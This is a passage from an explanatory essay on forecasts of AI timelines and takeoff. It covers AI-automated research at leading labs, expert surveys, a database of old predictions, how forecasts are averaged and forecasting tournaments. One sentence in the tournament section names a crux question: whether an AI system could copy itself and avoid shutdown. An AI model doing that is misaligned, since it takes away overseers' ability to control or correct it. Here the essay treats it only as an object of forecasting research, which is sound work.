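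Even such a rapid rise need not make progress much faster, as a rough calculation shows. If Claude did this 26% by itself and gave no help with the rest, the researchers could put all their time into the remaining 74%, and the company would do about 1.35 times as much work (1/0.74). If progress grows roughly with the square root of research effort, as the 2016 respondents' answers implied, it would be about 16% faster. By the same method, a tenfold speed-up would require AI to do about 99% of the work.

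The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead. It could be smaller if much of what Claude leads is work that nobody would otherwise have thought worth doing.

The amount of code written is an even less reliable measure of progress. According to *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (Infobae, 2026), each Anthropic engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. No intelligence explosion has happened, so progress has not risen in line with code.

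In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed, without help, the research tasks they were given. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they succeeded 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

These percentages depend on which tasks researchers hand over. If researchers give improved agents harder tasks, the success rate could stay flat while AI does much more. It could also rise because people learn which tasks to keep for themselves. Tasks that take a few hours also leave out most of what makes research difficult, such as deciding what to study for the next six months.

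OpenAI also reported that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, but running artificial researchers still costs money, and the chips they use could otherwise train models or run experiments. Yudkowsky and others had discussed this bottleneck before anyone could measure it.

### Whether research has become faster

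Google DeepMind published the most direct test. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, 2026) reported in October that the company had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

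This is good evidence against a large acceleration at one leading company up to that point, but weaker evidence that AI contributed nothing. If improvements become harder to find as the easy ones run out, progress might have slowed without AI's help, so a steady rise could still include a real contribution from AI. On a logarithmic index, a steady rise would also mean exponential growth in the underlying ability.

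The company's AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to take a different view a few weeks later. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He may have been describing newer developments than those in the October report. He may also have meant only that AI helps build its successors, which can be true at any speed of progress. The AAAI panel's definition of an intelligence explosion had the same ambiguity in 2009. Without a figure for how much progress sped up, his remark is evidence of self-improvement but not of an explosion.

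In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers what would happen within five years if AI did "nearly all research and development". None of these measurements can yet settle that question, because in August 2026 Claude led only about a quarter of research and development at Anthropic. The early figures also cover too short a time. In the simple equation for takeoff, strong and weak feedback produce almost the same growth in the first year, so researchers would need to see whether the speed-up keeps growing as AI improves.

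### Two forecasts from November 2026

Forecasters who looked at this evidence reached very different conclusions. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All the forecasters who contributed now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed progress. Previously, even the one who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They gave AI a 35% to 65% chance of beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

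Together, these forecasts imply a substantial chance that AI would go from replacing the best researchers to beating experts at almost everything within about a year. Earlier surveys had trouble isolating such a fast takeoff because they measured progress only from the point when machines could already do everything. The forecasts are also much bolder than the combined forecast from the 2023 survey, which gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, though HLMI is a somewhat stricter standard.

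The project's main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research. This is more relevant to the feedback loop than a count of tasks or lines of code. But the existing speed-up doesn't by itself imply full automation within about a year. That also depends on how readily AI can take over the remaining work, which one laboratory's experience so far can't show.

Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, expected a longer wait. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, then little more than two years away. His median date for full automation was 2040.

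Epoch AI had earlier contrasted Erdil's views with those of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Someone who thinks benchmarks measure little of what real work requires can expect AI to do very well on them and still expect human-level AI to take decades. Higher scores would therefore do little to resolve the disagreement between Erdil and Lifland. Repeated measurements of the speed of research, like the one from Google DeepMind, would be a better test of who is right.

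## Why experts disagreed and what that says about forecasting

Erdil and the AI Futures Project had much the same evidence about AI progress in November 2026, yet their forecasts were many years apart. Respondents to the 2016 survey disagreed at least as widely. Grace and her colleagues found that how early a date researchers gave varied with where they had studied, but not detectably with their experience or reputation.

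### Where the respondents studied

Grace and colleagues grouped respondents by the region where they took their first degree. In the combined forecasts, people who had studied in Asia gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America gave it a 50% chance within 74 years. The figures were 28 years for China and 76 years for the United States, the two countries with the most respondents. The survey's headline date was 2061, but it would have been 2046 if the survey had reached only the Asian group and 2090 if it had reached only the North American group.

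They also ran a regression, which estimates the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. Respondents with a North American degree forecast a wait about 2.9 times as long as those with an Asian degree, and respondents with a European degree forecast one about 1.7 times as long. Gender, citations and seniority had no significant effect.

These results make it hard to treat the dates as expert knowledge. If respondents had based their answers on what they knew about machine learning, the most experienced would probably have differed at least a little from the newcomers. Where someone took their first degree is a much weaker guide to what they know. Many respondents who had studied in Asia had since moved elsewhere, so two people could work in the same laboratory, read the same papers and still be on opposite sides of the gap. One guess is that people who grew up during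 China's rapid industrialisation expect all technology to move fast.

The gap appeared again in 2023, according to Grace's FAQ for AI Impacts. People who had studied in Asia also replied at only 84% of the overall rate, so the published date would probably have been slightly earlier if everyone had replied.

Respondents did not seem to realise how much they disagreed. In 2016, more than half of those who answered the question told AI Impacts that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. That could be literally true, since half of any group is in its middle half, but the middle half can cover a very wide range of views. Using the 2023 answers, Adamczewski estimated that the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. Researchers who wrongly believe their colleagues agree with them have little reason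 to look for arguments against their own view.

### A database of old predictions

Public predictions vary just as much. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed a database of 257 predictions about AI, going back to the 1950s, compiled for the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Ninety-five gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, for instance by taking the midpoint of a range. Gaps of fifty years between experts were common.

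Armstrong and Sotala used the predicted dates to test two popular theories about bad AI predictions. One, the Maes–Garreau law, is that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of those fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, so the predictions did not fit the theory.

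The other theory is that people always predict AI will arrive in 15 to 25 years. At that distance, a researcher's work seems important, but nobody can prove the prediction wrong during the researcher's career. The predictions fit this theory better. Of the 62 that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Scott Alexander later suspected that survey respondents had a similar habit when they gave dates for narrow tasks.

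A spreadsheet mistake produced one of the best-known results in Armstrong and Sotala's paper, that experts had added nothing because their predictions looked the same as everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each prediction was justified, and counted everything marked "expert authority" as an expert's prediction. As a result, Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and I. J. Good each appeared as both experts and non-experts, and the journalist Brad Darrach counted as an expert while the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel did not. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

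Armstrong then sorted the predictions by people's actual occupations:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

After the correction, the groups no longer look alike. The preference for dates 10 to 25 years away is strongest among AGI researchers and futurists, who have the most reason to want AI to be close. Each group is small, though. The correction removes the evidence that experts predict no differently from other people, but it doesn't show that they predict well.

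AI Impacts also removed duplicates and survey results from the database, which left 65 predictions. In its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the median predicted date in statements made since 2000 is 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. According to its *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, the gap is about five years between the most optimistic members of the two groups and at least sixty years between the least optimistic.

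People who made public predictions gave dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people did in surveys. Those who volunteer a prediction probably have something exciting to say, whereas a survey also reaches people who would never have raised the subject. Someone who knew the experts' views only from the news would therefore have thought the experts were more optimistic than they were.

### When expert judgement works

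Armstrong and Sotala's theoretical argument doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. It draws on research by the psychologists James Shanteau, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein into which tasks experts do well. Experts tend to be good at tasks that repeat and that they can break into parts and analyse objectively. Above all, they need to find out quickly whether they were right. A weather forecaster who predicts rain for tomorrow can check the forecast within a day and learn from hundreds of such forecasts a year.

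Someone who forecasts the date of human-level AI gets one answer, probably decades later. Forecasts about takeoff take even longer to check, because nobody can test them until HLMI exists. A respondent in 2016 who expected HLMI in 2061, and who estimated the chance of superintelligence within two years of it, would have to wait until 2063 for the result and would have no second case to learn from.

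Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished between progress that needs a lot of work and progress that needs a new idea. Managers can estimate fairly well when a video game will be finished, even though making one takes creativity, because they have seen many similar projects. Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that needs insight, and asked how anyone could estimate when it would be solved. They noted that mathematicians rarely try to make such forecasts for major problems, because new ideas are so hard to predict.

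Grace and colleagues were more hopeful in their 2016 survey paper. They acknowledged a long study in which political experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. But they pointed out that progress in fields such as computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been "impressively regular" over long periods, even though nobody can predict the individual breakthroughs. AI researchers might be able to use similar trends.

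This is a fair argument for taking their dates seriously, and it fits the 2016 respondents' good estimate of how many narrow tasks AI would master by 2023. It gives much less support to their answers about takeoff, because an intelligence explosion would be a sharp break in the trend, and being good at extending trends gives a researcher no special skill at predicting when one will break.

Experts can still improve their chances of being right by breaking the question into parts they know something about. For takeoff, these include how much adding researchers speeds up research and how much of the work has to wait for chips. The 2016 survey included questions of this kind, but Grace and colleagues did not combine the answers into a forecast of takeoff.

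### Averaging people who disagree

When experts disagree this much, a survey's headline result depends partly on how the researchers combine the answers. If one expert gives a 90% chance of HLMI by 2050 and another gives 10%, the average is 50%, which neither believes. That may be a sensible estimate for an outsider who trusts both equally, but it would be wrong to report that experts consider the odds even. The outsider would learn more from asking why the two disagree than from the average.

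If two experts say 10% and a third says 90%, the median is 10% and the mean is 37%. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a median of 10% and a mean of 19% for the chance of superintelligence within two years of high-level machine intelligence, so reporting the mean instead of the median nearly doubles the apparent probability of a fast takeoff.

Another method averages odds instead of probabilities. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The method multiplies two experts' odds, takes the square root and converts the result back to a probability. In Adamczewski's example, experts who say 1% and 10% get a combined forecast of 3.2%. If the more doubtful expert says 0.1% instead, the combined forecast falls to 1.0%, whereas the ordinary average only falls from 5.5% to about 5.1%. This method gives more weight to very low estimates, which is an advantage only if the people who give them have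 good reasons. A single answer of 0% also makes the combined forecast zero, whatever the other experts say. Many survey respondents answered 0% or 100%, so Adamczewski could not use the method.

Adamczewski tested how such choices affected the results of the 2023 survey. He first looked at the gamma curves that Grace and colleagues had fitted to each person's three answers. Some fitted badly. One respondent had given a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Yet when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that passed through all three points, the combined forecast barely changed.

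Two other choices mattered far more. Adamczewski used the median of people's curves instead of the mean, and he merged the answers about HLMI (every task) with those about the full automation of labour (every occupation), since the two describe almost the same event. The results were:

| Question and method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
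| Every occupation, mean | 2051 | 2110–16 | 2843 |
| Both together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The same survey can therefore produce a headline date of 2047, 2073 or about 2116. The merged forecast also reaches 80% earlier than either original. A minority of respondents gave low probabilities even for the distant future, which lowers the mean for centuries but has little effect on the median.

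Adamczewski had very little confidence that the median was an improvement, and said he chose it for convenience. He was more confident about merging the two questions, partly because readers were already choosing between them. Of the seven publications he found that reported either date, six gave only the HLMI date, which is about seventy years earlier, and one gave both.

In the answers about occupations, Adamczewski found one large cluster of probabilities near zero and another near 100% for 2080 and 2100. Any single figure between them would misrepresent almost everyone's view. He recommended showing the range of opinion on the graph and giving at least two dates instead of one.

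### Four months of argument

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to test whether experts would agree if they heard each other's reasons, which a survey can't show. The 89 experts and 80 superforecasters made forecasts alone, then worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their answers. The institute offered money for persuading others as well as for good forecasts.

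According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert's final forecast was a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster's was 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side "materially moved the other's views".

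The tournament included questions about both the arrival of advanced AI and its effects. Rose Hadshar and the institute summarised the median answers:

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% date for an advanced AI system | 2060 | 2046 |
| Chance of artificial general intelligence by 2100 | 75% | 85% |
| Chance that the world economy grows by over 15% in some year by 2100 | 2.75% | 19% |

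Both groups thought human-level AI was likely this century, but the experts thought explosive economic growth was about seven times as likely as the superforecasters did. The growth question used a figure of 15% a year, several times the usual rate, which makes it a rough proxy for a question about a technological speed-up. The main disagreement seems to have been over what AI would do after it arrived, although no more than about 35 superforecasters and 25 experts answered the questions about arrival.

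Discussion brought some people's forecasts closer together, mostly among superforecasters. The excerpted results in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* show that the spread of dates for advanced AI narrowed by 38% among superforecasters over the tournament but widened by 35% among AI specialists, only nine of whom answered.

Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence that supported their existing views, and did so more freely on long-term questions, where they could not soon be proved wrong. The people most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, which fits this explanation. They also overestimated how worried others were.

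Participants who commented on the institute's announcement gave more ordinary explanations. The discussion took place in written threads, replies could take more than a week, and the hastily written notes were tiring to read. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Perhaps people would have changed their minds if they had talked to each other instead of writing.

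### The search for a decisive question

The institute tried a more intensive version in April and May 2023. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. The organisers had picked people who disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap does not show how much experts in general disagree.

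The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, which are questions about events by 2030 whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether an evaluation group such as METR would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Yet participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between their forecasts. Faster progress on most AI capabilities was a weak crux, although people often argue about it.

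The sceptics and the worried group gave similar odds that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with medians of 90% and 88%. Their estimates of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future were much further apart, with a median of 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the worried group.

Much of this 405-year difference must come from what people expected to happen after human-level AI. Rosenberg and colleagues list the time until AI far surpasses humans among the main sources of disagreement. Some sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that would still need humans. They also started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued over the same choice of starting point in 2008 without settling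 it, and the two groups did not settle it in eight weeks of structured discussion.

Neither the experts nor the superforecasters have proved more accurate on short-term questions so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong...* scored the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had answers by 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four measures of AI progress, the experts gave an average probability of about 25% to what happened, and the superforecasters about 10%.

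Across all topics, the two groups were about equally accurate, because the experts had been less accurate on topics such as green hydrogen. Forecasters who did well on the short-term questions were about as worried about the long term as those who did badly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. Extending existing trends did at least as well, but that method is little help in predicting whether a trend will break.

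### Reasons to use the surveys anyway

A sceptical reader could conclude that the surveys carry almost no information about takeoff, because the answers about dates change with the wording of the question and with where respondents studied. Months of argument also hardly bring people closer to agreement. Armstrong and Sotala wrote that when experts with the same training reach opposite conclusions, those conclusions can't come from the training. They recommended being much less certain about any date, but they didn't recommend ignoring the question.

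Grace defended the surveys in her 2025 FAQ, beginning with who had answered. The 2023 response rate of 15% was higher than the roughly 10% that earlier research suggests for such a long mailing list. About 95% of people who answered one question reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. The invitation didn't mention risk. Respondents who had thought little about the social effects of very advanced AI gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, the same as the whole sample.

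This is good evidence that a worried minority did not produce the 5% figure. It doesn't show that the figure is accurate, since even a representative sample would only give us experts' guesses. Grace acknowledges that the experts' predictions are "inconsistent and unreliable". She points out that when answers vary so much, most individuals must be fairly far from the truth, though their combined answer could be closer.

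She gives two reasons to ask anyway. One is that people had often claimed that nobody working in AI was worried about it, and the surveys show that this is false. This reason holds even if the forecasts are worthless. It also applies to the intelligence explosion, because about three in ten respondents in 2016, 2022 and 2023 called the argument for one likely to be correct, so it is wrong to say that the field dismisses it.

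Her other reason is that governments can't avoid guessing. Deciding to rush or regulate a technology depends on some view of what it will do, and the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. The claim that informed people guess better is more open to doubt. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters were far more accurate than educated members of the public on questions that resolved within three years, but nobody knows whether that advantage extends to questions about takeoff.

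How much the disagreement matters depends on the decision. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would prevent $50 billion of damage if an explosion followed soon after HLMI. The measure is worth buying if the chance of such an explosion is above 2%. In 2016, three-quarters of respondents gave at least a 5% chance of a tenfold technological speed-up within two years of HLMI, so most of them should support the measure, provided they think it would work. If the measure cost $15 billion, it would be worth buying only if the chance were above 30%. More than half of the respondents were below 30% and at least a quarter were well above it, so the survey would give a government little help in deciding.
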